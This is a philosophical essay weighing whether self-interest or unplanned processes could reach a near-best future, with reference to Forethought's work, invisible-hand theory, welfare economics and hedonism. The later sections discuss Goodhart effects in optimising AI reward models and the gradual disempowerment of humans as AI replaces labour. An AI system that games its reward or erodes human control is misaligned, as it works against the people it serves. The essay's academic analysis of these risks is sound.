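The word "narrow" has the same problem. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defines a narrow target by how unlikely society is to hit it with no more effort than today's. It follows almost automatically that society is unlikely to hit such a target without aiming, so talk of coincidence adds nothing to the argument. If the chance is below 1% with today's effort, it is presumably no higher with no effort, though it could be if people who aim at the good mostly get in the way.

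A successful explanation of how society could hit a narrow target without aiming would then show that the target was never narrow. For example, if somebody proved that self-interest gives humanity a 50% chance of a mostly-great future, the target would not count as narrow, because 50% is far above 1%.

But Moorhouse and MacAskill also use "narrow" in another way. When they say that linear views require "some *very* specific use" of resources, they mean that few possibilities count as success, and they leave open how likely those possibilities are. At the end of *No Easy Eutopia*, they suggest that a narrow target might "exert some kind of gravitational pull" even on a society that doesn't much care about reaching it. A strong pull would make the target broad by their official definition, so the suggestion makes sense only if "narrow" means that mostly-great futures are a small part of what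 is possible.

With this second meaning, premise 1 is easier to defend but proves much less. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that only a tiny fraction of possible genomes of a given size code for an animal with working wings, yet flight evolved more than once. Very few ways of shaping metal make an aeroplane, yet people have built many. They use these examples to warn against inferring from a narrow target that the future must be nearly worthless. MacAskill had once estimated that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its possible value. Arguments like those in the essay moved him to nearly 10%, and further analysis to between 5% and 10%. His change of mind shows that little follows from the size of the target alone, but it doesn't show that he expects success without people aiming at the good, since most of the essay's hopeful arguments are about people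 who do aim at it and who come to agree or bargain with others.

So when "narrow" means a small part of the possibilities, the argument depends on premise 4. The size of the target still matters, because a smaller target needs a stronger connection. If luck alone gives a 10% chance, a connection has to make success only five times as likely to raise the chance to 50%. If luck gives 0.1%, it has to make success 500 times as likely. But anyone making the argument still has to show that no such connection exists.

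### How strong a connection, and how likely?

Gregory Lewis's warning about "suspicious convergence" gives some reason to accept premise 4. In his example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she mainly cares about human welfare, he tells her that donating to the opera is best for that too. Lewis grants that two goals often go together to some extent. People who run fast also tend to throw far, but the best runner is seldom the best thrower, partly because athletes at that level train for one at the expense of the other. Lewis suspects that Oliver chose the opera first and looked for reasons afterwards. The same suspicion applies to the claim that the world people would build for themselves is also very nearly the best possible world, but it applies much less to the claim that such a world would be pretty good.

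A hypothetical example shows how much a correlation can matter. Suppose every possible future has one score for how strongly ordinary motives favour it and another for how good it is, and the two scores together follow a bell curve. If the scores are unrelated, a future at the 99th percentile for what ordinary motives favour has a 1% chance of being among the best 1% of futures. The chance rises to about 9% if the correlation is 0.5, and to about 30% if it is 0.9. Even with a correlation of 0.9, which would be very high in social science, failure is still more likely than success. But success is thirty times as likely as it would be if the scores were unrelated, and with a 30% chance, reaching a future that good would hardly be an extraordinary coincidence.

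Nobody knows how strong the real connection is, so a forecast has to cover several possibilities. Let *c* be the chance that some explanation is true, *s* the chance of a mostly-great future if it is true, and *l* the chance by luck alone if it isn't. Then

chance of a mostly-great future = *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *l*

Suppose the explanation has a 10% chance of being true, success is an even bet if it is, and luck gives 0.1%. The explanation contributes 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Luck contributes 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.09%. The total is about 5%, and nearly all of it comes from an explanation that is probably false. Other starting numbers give other results, with luck held at 0.1%:

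| Chance that the explanation is true | Chance of success if it is true | Total chance of success | Part of the total that comes from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.1% | none |
| 0.2% | 50% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 2% | 50% | 1.1% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.1% | 98% |
| 60% | 1% | 0.6% | 94% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill are right that luck is not worth counting on. If an explanation of this strength has even a 2% chance of being true, it accounts for more than nine-tenths of the chance of a very good future. But to conclude that the total chance is below 1%, a person would have to be more than 98% sure that no such explanation is true. Four rival explanations, each with a 3% chance of being true and each giving an even chance of success, would together give a 6% chance of success.

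The last row of the table describes a weak connection that probably exists. It adds about an eighth as much to the chance of a mostly-great future as the strong connection that probably doesn't exist. Evidence that ordinary motives make the world better therefore raises that chance only a little, unless it is also evidence that those motives lead most of the way to such a future.

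## What would remove the coincidence?

If there is a strong connection between ordinary motives and a very good future, some process must keep moving society towards good outcomes even though nobody chooses them because they are good. The case for such a process depends on two claims. The first is that people, or the values and institutions that spread among them, tend towards outcomes with some particular feature, such as wealth or staying power. The second is that futures with a great deal of that feature are nearly the best ones. Evidence for the first claim comes from economics, biology and history, while the second belongs to ethics, and establishing either one does not support the other. Even if an economist proved that trade will make everybody rich, we would still need a reason to think that a rich world is a near-best one.

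### The paid crew and the evolved wing

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives two models of such a process. In one, sailors who don't care about the island reach it because they want their wages. In the other, animals evolve flight without trying to.

Whether the owner pays the helmsman for holding a course or pays the whole crew on arrival, the wages only give the sailors a reason to go to an island that somebody else chose. The model therefore shows that most of the people involved needn't care where they are going, but it doesn't show that nobody needs to care.

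A fishing boat could reach the island without aiming for it. Its crew follows the fish, which gather in the shallows there. Nobody arranged the reward with the island in mind, but someone who knew where the fish gather could have predicted the landing without assuming any luck. An unaimed route to a near-best future would need a similar fact, one that makes people who pursue what they want end up with what is best.

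Nobody set the rewards that led to flight. Animals that could glide a little further left more offspring, and small improvements added up to wings separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. So an aimless process can produce a very improbable result repeatedly. But people picked out flight as a target after it had evolved. The same process also produced tapeworms and smallpox, which are equally improbable arrangements of matter. If someone had chosen an improbable design in advance, and it didn't help animals breed, evolution would not have produced it. Flight is therefore a good model for the future only if being good helps a society, or whatever else is competing, to survive and spread.

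### Order without a designer

Social theorists have studied processes like these since the eighteenth century. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In his example, the man who first claimed a field and promised it to his heirs didn't see that he was laying the foundations of civil law.

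The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *Kinds of Order in Society* (1964), compares such institutions to crystals. Nobody could build a crystal by placing its molecules one at a time, but a chemist can create the conditions in which one forms. Similarly, in a market, each person responds to the circumstances he knows about, and together people adapt to far more circumstances than any one of them could know. But this indirect method gives less control. The chemist controls the general character of the crystal but not its size or the position of any molecule, and Hayek thought that lawmakers can likewise choose rules under which a certain kind of order will form, but not the details of that order. If only a few very specific futures are mostly great, good rules won't be enough unless the details of the order that forms under them also turn out right.

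The philosopher Robert Nozick borrowed Adam Smith's phrase "invisible hand" to name explanations of how a pattern that looks designed arose among people who didn't have it in mind. His *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (1994) describes two processes that can produce such a pattern. In a filtering process, something eliminates whatever doesn't fit the pattern, as natural selection eliminates animals that leave no offspring. In an equilibrium process, each person adjusts to the people nearby, which changes those people's circumstances in turn, and the adjustments eventually produce the pattern.

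*Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987) describes a similar distinction that another philosopher, Edna Ullmann-Margalit, had drawn in 1978. An *aggregate* explanation traces, stage by stage, how the separate actions of many people produce a result that none of them intended. A *functional-evolutionary* explanation starts from what an institution does for a society and infers that it survived because it helped the society succeed. The rain ceremonies of the Hopi, for example, may have lasted because they regularly brought the group's scattered members together, whether or not they brought rain.

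In a later paper, *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason* (1997), Ullmann-Margalit argues that conservatives can use the invisible hand against liberals and social planners only because they conflate these two models. An aggregate explanation shows that nobody planned an institution, while an evolutionary one gives some reason to think the institution is useful. Someone who confuses the two can conclude that an institution must exist for a good reason just because nobody planned it.

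### Unplanned and good

Nozick warns that the notion of an invisible-hand explanation is "descriptive, not normative", and one of his standard examples, from the economist Thomas Schelling, is a process with an ugly result. In Curren's account of it, 35 white and 35 black people live in random order along a line of 70 houses. Each person wants only to avoid being in a racial minority among the nearest houses, four on either side. Anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest spot that meets this condition. After two rounds of moving, everyone is content and the line has split into six segregated clusters, though nobody was aiming for segregation.

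Ferguson and Hayek knew this too. Right after the man with the field, Ferguson describes the man who first agreed to follow a leader. He didn't see that he was setting an example of permanent subordination, which would let greedy men seize his possessions. Hayek observes that nearly everyone in a market economy works for an income, and that this is enough to create some sort of order. But he says the order will be "beneficent" only if people also follow rules of morals and law.

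Evolution doesn't guarantee a very good future either. Whitman (1998), in *Hayek contra Pangloss on Evolutionary Systems*, defends Hayek against critics who thought he considered every surviving tradition good. Hayek had denied this outright, saying that cockroaches have also survived for a long time and that he didn't credit them with moral value. Whitman adds that selection often fails even by its own standard, because it has had limited time to work and the environment keeps changing. He argues that we have even less reason to expect it to meet an independent standard, except perhaps "purely by coincidence". So anyone who explains a near-best future by selection still has to explain why the things that spread are also the things worth having.

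*The Evolution of the Market*, an essay on Hayek's last book, shows how even a trading practice can spread without being good for the group. Suppose a few members of a self-sufficient fishing people start trading with outsiders and do well out of it. Their neighbours copy them, and soon the whole group trades. Trading spreads because it benefits each person who takes it up, and it would spread just as surely if the extra fishing were going to wipe out the fish.

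Some unplanned orders are still very good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* describes languages as highly refined adaptations to their speakers' needs, though it adds that calling any of them optimally efficient would make no sense. Tieffenbach (2013), in *Invisible-hand explanations*, retells an example from John Millar, a follower of Adam Smith. As slave owners acquired more slaves, they had to house them further away, where the slaves were harder to watch and did less work. Eventually it cost less to reward people for working than to force them, and owners who wanted only to save money ended slavery.

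Millar's account can't be the whole history, since many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, as Forethought mentions. But it is the kind of explanation that would remove the coincidence, because it ties a good outcome to something the owners already wanted. Such a tie can depend heavily on circumstances, since the same greed would have kept slavery going where forcing people to work still cost owners little.

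### Four tests

Anyone who proposes a mechanism for reaching a near-best future without aiming at it should be able to answer four questions. The fishing boat example shows why each question matters.

- Does the mechanism cover every factor that matters? Settlers need fresh water, timber and a safe harbour, and fish lead only to shallow water.
- Does it still work when people pursue their goals with great power? A crew with enough equipment could farm its fish in the open sea and never go near land.
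- Will it last? The shoals may move next season, and the boat would follow them.
- Does it keep the aim out? If somebody stocked the bay in order to draw ships to the best island, the voyage had an aim after all.

### Covering every factor

The toy model in *No Easy Eutopia* multiplies together five factors, each equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1. Forethought assumes that the factors are independent, so a very good future needs five separate pieces of luck. A single cause behind all five would reduce that to one. The essay doesn't work out this case, but the calculation is short. If all five factors always have the same score *X*, then

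*V* = *X*⁵

The mean of *X*⁵ is 1/6, or about 0.17, and *V* exceeds 0.5 whenever *X* exceeds 0.87.

| | Five independent factors | Five factors that rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Median value | 0.009 | 0.03 |
| Share of futures above 0.5 | 0.08% | 13% |

Linking the factors so that they tend to succeed or fail together makes a value above 0.5 about 170 times as likely, even though each factor is no more likely to go well than before. So a mechanism can make a good future much more likely without favouring good outcomes for any single factor. But 87% of futures still fall short of 0.5, and the typical one has only 3% of the maximum value. Doing much better would also require making the individual factors more likely to go well.

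If there is such a push, the link can even lower the share of good futures. Suppose the push keeps every factor between 0.8 and 1. About 86% of futures then exceed 0.5 if the factors are independent, but only about 65% if they move together. This is because high factors can offset lower ones when they vary independently, but not when all the factors are low at the same time.

A mechanism that misses a factor is much less effective. Suppose it holds some of the five factors at 0.95 and leaves the others to chance. If one factor is left to chance, 39% of futures exceed 0.5. With two, 10% do, and with three, 2% do. Real mechanisms often have such gaps. For example, victims' protests can help end an injustice, but only if the victims are able to protest.

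### Pursuing a stand-in

What people pursue might be a *stand-in* for the good, meaning something that tends to accompany it, as wealth tends to accompany health. To see how closely the two have to match, suppose that society can choose among 10,000 options, whose goodness follows a bell curve, and that it chooses the one that scores highest on the stand-in. On average,

goodness of the chosen option = correlation × top score on the stand-in

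with both scores in standard deviations above the average. The top score among 10,000 options is about 3.85. If the correlation between the stand-in and goodness is 0.5, the chosen option should be about 1.93 standard deviations better than average, which is half the score of the best option available.

Half sounds like enough for a mostly-great future, but a standard deviation isn't a unit of value. On the moral views that make the target narrow, the best options are far better than the merely good ones. As an invented example, let value be the exponential of twice the goodness score *g*:

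*v* = *e*²ᵍ

An average option then has a value of 1, and the best has a value of about 2,200. With a correlation of 0.5, the median result is about 47, or roughly 2% of the best. The average result is closer to a tenth of the best, because a few lucky choices have very high values. With a correlation of 0.9, the median result is 46% of the best.

Power makes the requirement stricter, since a more powerful society has more options to choose from:

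| Number of options | Typical share of the best value, correlation 0.5 | Typical share of the best value, correlation 0.9 | Correlation needed for a typical share of half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 61% | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 46% | 0.91 |
| 1 million | 0.8% | 38% | 0.93 |
| 1 billion | 0.2% | 30% | 0.94 |

People living through this would see life get better and better, even as society fell further and further behind what it could have had. With a correlation of 0.5, the typical result rises from about 12 times the value of an average option to about 440 times as the number of options grows from a hundred to a billion. This result depends on the invented exponential relationship between the goodness score and value. If value equalled the score, or levelled off at high scores, a much weaker correlation would be enough. How strong the correlation has to be therefore depends partly on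 ethics, and people with fussier views will need a stronger one.

### Goodhart's law

These shortfalls are a mild case of *Goodhart's law*, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people try to use it to control things. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of rational agents, gives an existing list of four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The table involves only the regressional kind, in which the stand-in is an imperfect guide, so the top option's high score is partly due to error.

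In the extremal kind, people have enough power to leave the range in which the stand-in and the goal went together. Once a crew starts farming fish in the open sea, a big catch no longer has anything to do with land. People may get little warning, because the stand-in can work well as long as they pursue it weakly. This is a problem for arguments from history, since people in the past had far less power than a very advanced civilisation would have.

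Machine learning researchers train systems to score well on some measure of what they want, and they have recently worked out when such a measure fails. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) argue that this depends critically on the *tail* of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how common very large errors are. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further becomes useless, and strong when it does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case, in which pursuing the measure stays useful because the goal has a heavier tail than the errors, so a very high score usually reflects real value.

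Two stand-ins with the same correlation can therefore give very different results. With 10,000 options, as before, a stand-in might be exactly right about nearly all of them but overrate one in a thousand by between 50 and 150 standard deviations. Its correlation with goodness would be about 0.29. If its errors followed a bell curve, the option it rated highest would be about 1.1 standard deviations better than average. But here one of the roughly ten overrated options is chosen, and it is hardly better than an option picked at random.

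Where the errors fall also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that optimizing a measure doesn't backfire if its errors are unrelated to how good an option is and light-tailed, so that huge errors are extremely rare. But it also gives an example in which the errors affect only middling options, those within one standard deviation of the average value. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling options that the measure overrates. As the score rises, the average value of these options should approach one standard deviation above the average, the top of the middling range, because options there need the smallest errors to reach a high score. The paper instead gives the limit as 0, the average. With either limit, the value of the chosen option stops rising however hard anybody optimizes the measure.

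This may happen in practice. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found that pushing AI systems to score higher on small reward models, learned stand-ins for what people want, eventually made the results worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* finds that the errors of such models look light-tailed, and suggests that they cluster where the results are bad. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, are more reassuring about light tails. They find that when the goal and the errors are both light-tailed, a link between them doesn't change the nature of the effect, presumably because they consider other kinds of link. But they too have an example, with a light-tailed goal and heavy-tailed errors, in which pushing too hard does harm.

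Forethought's argument that the best uses of resources are far better than nearly all others gives some reason to hope for the benign case. If it is right, real value has a heavy tail, which makes the target narrow but would also help keep the pursuit of a stand-in useful. Useful results can still fall far short of the best, as in the table, where adding options always increases the value achieved but reduces it as a share of the best value available. Nobody knows how heavy the tail of errors is when the stand-in is money, popularity or survival. These results also all concern somebody who picks the top scorer from a set of options. Societies push in several directions at once, which might spare them the worst errors but also keep them from the best outcomes.

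### Lasting

A mechanism that brought society to a near-best condition for a century and then stopped working would capture very little of the future's value if most of that value lies further ahead. Curren's objection to Ullmann-Margalit bears on whether such a mechanism would last. Ullmann-Margalit held that a stage-by-stage account of how an institution arose also helps explain why it endures. Curren replies that such a history needn't reveal how the finished institution works. Similarly, knowing how an engine was assembled may not tell a mechanic what each part supplies to the others, which he has to know to understand why it keeps running.

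Natural selection explains how birds came to fly, but many species that settled on remote islands without predators later lost the ability, because flight was no longer worth the energy it took. Millar's mechanism would be just as reversible. If owners freed their slaves because wages had become cheaper than force, a cheap new method of surveillance could give them a reason to enslave people again.

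### Keeping the aim out

Nozick tried to explain how a state could arise from private protection agencies without anybody intending to found one. Tieffenbach reports an objection by the philosopher Gerald Gaus that Nozick's leading agency is trying to get a monopoly on authorising the use of force. That is so close to aiming at a state that a state is an unsurprising result. An argument about the future could go wrong in the same way if its supposedly self-interested people want a world in which everyone flourishes, and care whether they have understood flourishing correctly, because they are then already close to aiming at the good.

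The aim can also belong to someone other than the people who produce the result. In a fable by La Fontaine that Tieffenbach discusses, a father tells his lazy sons that there is treasure in the ground. They dig up the land and find nothing, but the digging makes the soil so fertile that they grow rich anyway. Tieffenbach uses the fable to show that people can get a result they wanted without bringing it about intentionally, because it came about in a way they hadn't imagined. But the father had wanted them to work the land from the start.

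Tieffenbach would let an invisible-hand explanation include people who intend the result, as long as each thinks of it as his own contribution and not as something they are doing together. One of her examples, from the philosopher John Searle, is a group of businessmen who learned at business school that they can best help humanity by pursuing their own profit, and who each pursue it for that reason. They may fit her definition, but they don't show that nobody needs to aim at the good. If they would give up business on learning of a better way to help, they are aiming at the good and using profit only as a method.

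Whole institutions raise the same difficulty. Nozick thought that Western markets had mostly developed gradually, without anyone intending a market society, but he asked what to say about them now that people maintain them partly because they like the results. The test that separated the two Alices applies here too. Suppose people learned that another arrangement would have better results overall. If they would keep their markets anyway, out of habit or because the markets make them rich, then no aim at the good is keeping those markets in place. If they would switch, then an aim at the good is part of what keeps the markets in place, and their success doesn't show that society would do as well without that aim.

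## Would it be enough for everyone to pursue their own interest?

Most people who have worked for money wanted it for themselves and their families. Hardly any were trying to enrich the whole world, yet humanity is vastly richer than it was a few centuries ago. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this as the model for a hopeful argument. If people seeking wealth for themselves made humanity wealthy, then people seeking good lives for themselves might make the future good. This would not be a coincidence, because each person's wish for a good life would help bring that future about.

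In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described how self-interest can serve others. He wrote that we get our dinner because the butcher, the brewer and the baker are self-interested, not because they are kind, and that we talk to them about what they stand to gain, never about what we need. A customer who buys a loaf for a penny values the loaf more than the penny, while the baker would rather have the penny, so both gain from the sale without having to care how much bread the town has. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people can gain from cooperating at every scale, from small groups to international trade.

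But growth so far shows only that people are much richer than they were, not that they are nearly as rich as they could have been. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that self-interest would produce nearly as much wealth in the long run as a "termite-like" drive to enrich the whole world. Wealth is also unusually easy to pursue, since everybody can see what money is for, while it is harder to see what makes a life good.

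### What trade guarantees

Economists have turned Smith's idea into a theorem. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved the *first welfare theorem* in its modern form in 1951. According to the theorem, if people in a market trade at the going prices until supply equals demand for everything, the result is *Pareto efficient*, meaning nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

For the theorem to hold, everything people care about must have a price, so that a factory pays for the smoke it blows over its neighbours. Also, nobody can be big enough to set prices, and everyone must always want a little more of something.

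To prove this, suppose there were another way to share out the same goods that made one person, Ann, better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, Ann's new share must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new share must cost at least as much as what they have now. Otherwise they could have bought it and spent the money left over on something else they wanted. So the new shares together would cost more than the old ones, which is impossible because they contain the same goods at the same prices.

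Suppose that Ann has 50 loaves of bread and Ben has 50 bottles of wine, and that each stands for thousands of similar people, so that neither can set the price. Let each person's wellbeing be

*w* = √(loaves) + √(bottles)

so that each extra loaf or bottle helps less than the one before. At the start, each has a wellbeing of about 7. They swap 25 loaves for 25 bottles, and each ends up with a wellbeing of 10. Any further change that helped one of them would hurt the other.

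Suppose instead that Ann starts with 49 loaves and 49 bottles, and Ben with one of each. Neither can offer a swap that the other would accept, so they don't trade, and this outcome is efficient too. Ann's wellbeing is 14 and Ben's is 2, for a total of 16. An equal split would give 20. The theorem rules out waste, but it doesn't rank efficient outcomes, and some of them may be far from the best.

The guarantee also concerns what people want, whether or not it is good for them. An efficient market will keep supplying Ben with alcohol even if he is drinking himself to death. And the guarantee may not hold in the very long run. The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 1958 that it can fail if one generation follows another without end, even when all the usual conditions hold.

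### Experiences that reveal their own goodness

Someone who thinks that self-interest leads to a near-best future therefore needs a reason to expect one of the *best* efficient outcomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill build the most favourable case they can from two claims. The first is that the value of the future is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and the second, which they call meta-ethical hedonism, is that anyone who has a good experience learns from it that it is good.

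A note in Forethought's essay explains the second claim by comparing goodness to pain. It is hard to imagine being in agony without thinking you are, which suggests that being in pain is much like thinking you are in pain. If goodness works the same way, anyone who has a superb experience will tend to believe it is superb. People seeking the best life for themselves would then all come to enjoy the same kinds of experience. If value is the sum of wellbeing, a world full of such lives could be near-best, and would look much like a world people built out of benevolence.

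This would explain how everyone in a world could be like Jules, who is drawn to pleasure without thinking of it as right. The right thing would attract everyone who came across it, including aliens and artificial minds that had the same experiences as humans.

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu defends a version of the second claim in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*. He argues that nearly all our ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable. People have disagreed so much, even about genocide, that many of them must be wrong, so whatever gave them their beliefs can't be reliable. His example in *The epistemic argument for hedonism* is the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor part of a happy ending.

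Sinhababu thinks we can make an exception for one process, *phenomenal introspection*, in which a person attends to what an experience is like. It is reliable on ordinary matters, such as whether a sound is loud or a yellow is bright. It also produces the belief that pleasure is good, and he thinks we should trust it there too, as Galileo could trust a telescope about Jupiter's moons after it had proved accurate about distant things on Earth. We can't introspect on other people's experiences, but if theirs are exactly like ours, they must be equally good. People who think some pleasures are bad, perhaps because they feel guilty about sex, got that belief from a less reliable process. Sinhababu admits that he sometimes doubts whether pleasure is good, until eating or drinking something nice convinces him again.

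Joe Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), argues that introspection can't show us that pleasure is good. If goodness is something over and above the natural world, attending closely to a feeling tells us only about the feeling, which is natural, and not about whether it is good. If goodness is part of the natural world, we still have to work out which part the word "good" refers to, and knowing exactly how pleasure feels doesn't tell us. Carlsmith agrees that people are unusually sure that pleasure is good, but he denies that their certainty has a specially trustworthy source.

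Sinhababu has a partial answer. He thinks that pleasure and goodness are the same thing, as water and H₂O are, and he reaches this partly through introspection and partly by ruling out rival sources of moral belief. Much of the dispute is about whether people know that pleasure is good, but self-interest can work without that knowledge, as long as the best experiences attract the people who have them.

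That weaker claim has difficulties too. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people value many experiences that don't attract them in any simple way, such as sad films and gruelling exercise. They also cite Derek Parfit, who compared quenching a thirst, listening to music, solving a problem, reading a tragedy and knowing that one's child is happy, and found no distinctive quality that they share. Sinhababu replies that these experiences all feel good, just as a lemon and a sunny sky both look bright. He is willing to accept that, if this is wrong, there are several kinds of pleasure, each with its own kind of goodness. People would then have to weigh one kind against another, and they might do so differently.

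Recognising the best experiences wouldn't always lead people to seek them, either. Sinhababu's account of moral concepts doesn't tie them to motivation, so on his view a person could know an experience is good without wanting it. And nobody can introspect an experience they have never had. If a few kinds of experience are far better than the rest, as Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect, people might settle for something pleasant long before they come across the best.

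Moorhouse and MacAskill think both claims have some merit but advise against confidence in either. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone gives each claim an independent 30% chance of being true, and thinks self-interest would have an even chance of success if both were. Self-interest then adds 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 4.5 percentage points, to her estimate of the chance of a mostly-great future. That is far more than luck is likely to add. But an even chance may be generous, because self-interested people could fall short in several ways even if both claims are true.

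### People who don't exist yet

In the first example, Ann and Ben reached a total wellbeing of 20 by trading. Suppose nobody can live on less than one loaf and one bottle. The same food could then support 50 people, each with a wellbeing of 2, for a total of 100. If value is the sum of wellbeing, Ann and Ben's world has only a fifth of the value possible, even though it is efficient. Trading won't lead them to the larger world, because each of them would fall from 10 to 2, and the 48 people who would gain don't exist and so can't offer them anything.

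Most people like having children, but they have chosen smaller families as societies have grown richer. The fertility rate in the United States fell below four children per woman in the late nineteenth century. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if it had never done so, the country would now have more than a billion people. Self-interested couples have as many children as they enjoy having, which may be far fewer than the number that would add most to the total.

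The defender could instead deny that creating happy people makes the world better. Many people hold this view, which implies that the missing 48 are no loss. But she would then have to give up the claim that value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, which was half of the case for self-interest, and find another reason to think that self-interested people would get close to the best outcome.

A more ingenious reply is to let whoever creates a new mind keep part of what it earns. Selfish people would then create new minds as long as doing so was profitable. This could fill the universe with people, but their creators would choose which people to create based on what they would produce.

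### Minds made to work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future that the economist Robin Hanson has imagined, in which copies of human minds run on computers and do nearly all the work. Competition leaves a population mostly of short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Whether such a future is good depends on what the copies' lives are like, and the people paying for the copies have no selfish reason to care. Markets supply whatever buyers will pay for and, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, they still support a widespread trade in human beings.

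As Christiano argued, productive minds need not be happy. Someone who thinks self-interest is enough might answer that pleasure is useful. Kulveit and colleagues observe that natural selection often promotes animals' welfare without aiming at it, because enjoying food keeps an animal fed and enjoying company helps it cooperate. A digital worker that liked its job might do it better, and if building in contentment cost little, its maker would have no reason to leave it out.

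But pain is useful as well, because it teaches animals to avoid injury. And makers who add pleasure to get more work will stop when adding more is no longer worthwhile to them. The result might be a population of mildly contented workers. On the views that make the target narrow, that could be a tiny fraction of the value the same computers could have produced.

The defender could also propose a law under which digital workers own themselves and can refuse bad jobs, so that they could bargain for good lives. But their makers would decide what these workers want. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people could design workers who never complain and who really enjoy a kind of servitude that might still be bad. A right to refuse wouldn't help workers designed never to want to refuse. If pleasure is the only good, there may be nothing wrong with happy servants, but people who also value freedom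 cannot accept them.

### Experiences that only other minds can have

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best experiences may be out of reach for human beings because only very different minds could have them, just as no bat could experience human life and still be a bat. People could then bring them about for somebody else but not for themselves, and self-interest would give them no reason to do it.

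*Convergence and Compromise* mentions two possible replies in a note. One is that personal identity may be fluid enough for the best experiences to be open to many kinds of people after all. Someone might redesign her mind a little at a time, finding each step an improvement and still thinking of herself as the same person, until she was nothing like a human. This could work, but if the route to the best kind of mind passes through worse ones, a self-interested person will stop before reaching it.

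The other reply is that people might, after enough reflection, stop caring whether an experience is theirs. They would then want the best experiences to exist, whoever had them. That could well lead to a very good future, but these people would no longer be pursuing their own interest. Some of them might be like Jules, and could still count as having reached a very good future without aiming at it. Others would be close to aiming at the good.

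### Nature, beauty and equality

Even if self-interested people promoted everyone's wellbeing, they might neglect any value that isn't good for anyone. Moorhouse and MacAskill give nature and beauty as possible examples. People pay to protect what they enjoy, so self-interest might save the Alps and a few beautiful planets, but it gives nobody a reason to spare a galaxy that no one will ever visit.

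A defender can deny that anything matters unless it is good for somebody. Sinhababu would say that we have no reliable way of learning that unvisited galaxies have value, though he says only that we should doubt such values and does not reject them. This reply depends on the argument Carlsmith attacks, and someone unsure about that argument should also be unsure whether the loss of unvisited galaxies matters.

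On some egalitarian views, making well-off people even better off can make the world worse, because it widens the gap between them and everybody else. A trade could then benefit everyone who took part in it and still be bad overall.

Economists can reply with the second welfare theorem. Under somewhat stricter conditions, people can reach any efficient outcome by trading if someone first redistributes what they start with. In the unequal example, moving 24 loaves and 24 bottles from Ann to Ben would give them equal shares and the highest total two people can have. But someone has to order the transfer. Poor people might vote for it out of self-interest, which would work as long as they outnumbered the rich and their votes counted.

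### Missing one's own good

A selfish person can also fail to get what is best for her. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if there is one correct account of a good life, most people may not find it obvious, and may not be drawn to it even after reflection. For example, a life of pure pleasure might be best, but many people wouldn't want to become machines for producing pleasant feelings.

In one of Carlsmith's examples, a physicist named Phoebe would rather do real physics and live with her real family than have a somewhat more pleasant life in an experience machine, which would feed her a convincing illusion. She has even hung a notarised refusal on her front door. Her neighbour Allan has concluded from his reading that only pleasure and pain matter, so he drugs her and puts her in the machine. Carlsmith uses the story to describe a moral intuition that isn't about pleasure, but it also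 bears on whether pursuing self-interest is enough. If Allan is right about what matters, Phoebe was turning down her own good, and she got it only because somebody else was trying to do what was best. If he is wrong, pleasure isn't the whole of a good life, and the strong appeal of pleasant experiences could lead people away from the best lives.

A defender might expect people like Phoebe to change their minds if they got better advice or spent an hour in the machine. But Phoebe would first have to agree to the hour, and she might suspect that wanting to stay afterwards would only show that the machine had changed her.

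Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a case for self-interest might also work if a good life instead consists in getting what one wants. Phoebe then loses nothing by refusing. But the sum of satisfied wants would be greatest in a world full of minds with strong wants that take almost no resources to satisfy. People who want real physics and real families have no selfish reason to hand over their resources to such minds, so this view again faces the problem of people who don't exist yet.

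### When nobody needs the workers

The argument from wealth also assumes that most people have something to sell. Kulveit and colleagues think this has protected people more than they realise. Pay for work has made up about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. Farmers, shippers and baristas provide a customer's coffee because they want her money, and she has money mainly because someone wants her work.

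States have also needed people to pay taxes, fight, and serve as officials, and an official might refuse a monstrous order. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the need for educated workers and willing soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even harmful ideologies had limits, because one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end this dependence if it came to do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. Firms and governments would then lose much of their reason to serve people. This could happen even if no AI system sought power and each did what its operators asked. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to *rentier states*, which live on outside income such as oil revenue and so can be less attentive to their citizens.

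It distinguishes two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable or grow richer but control less and less of what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

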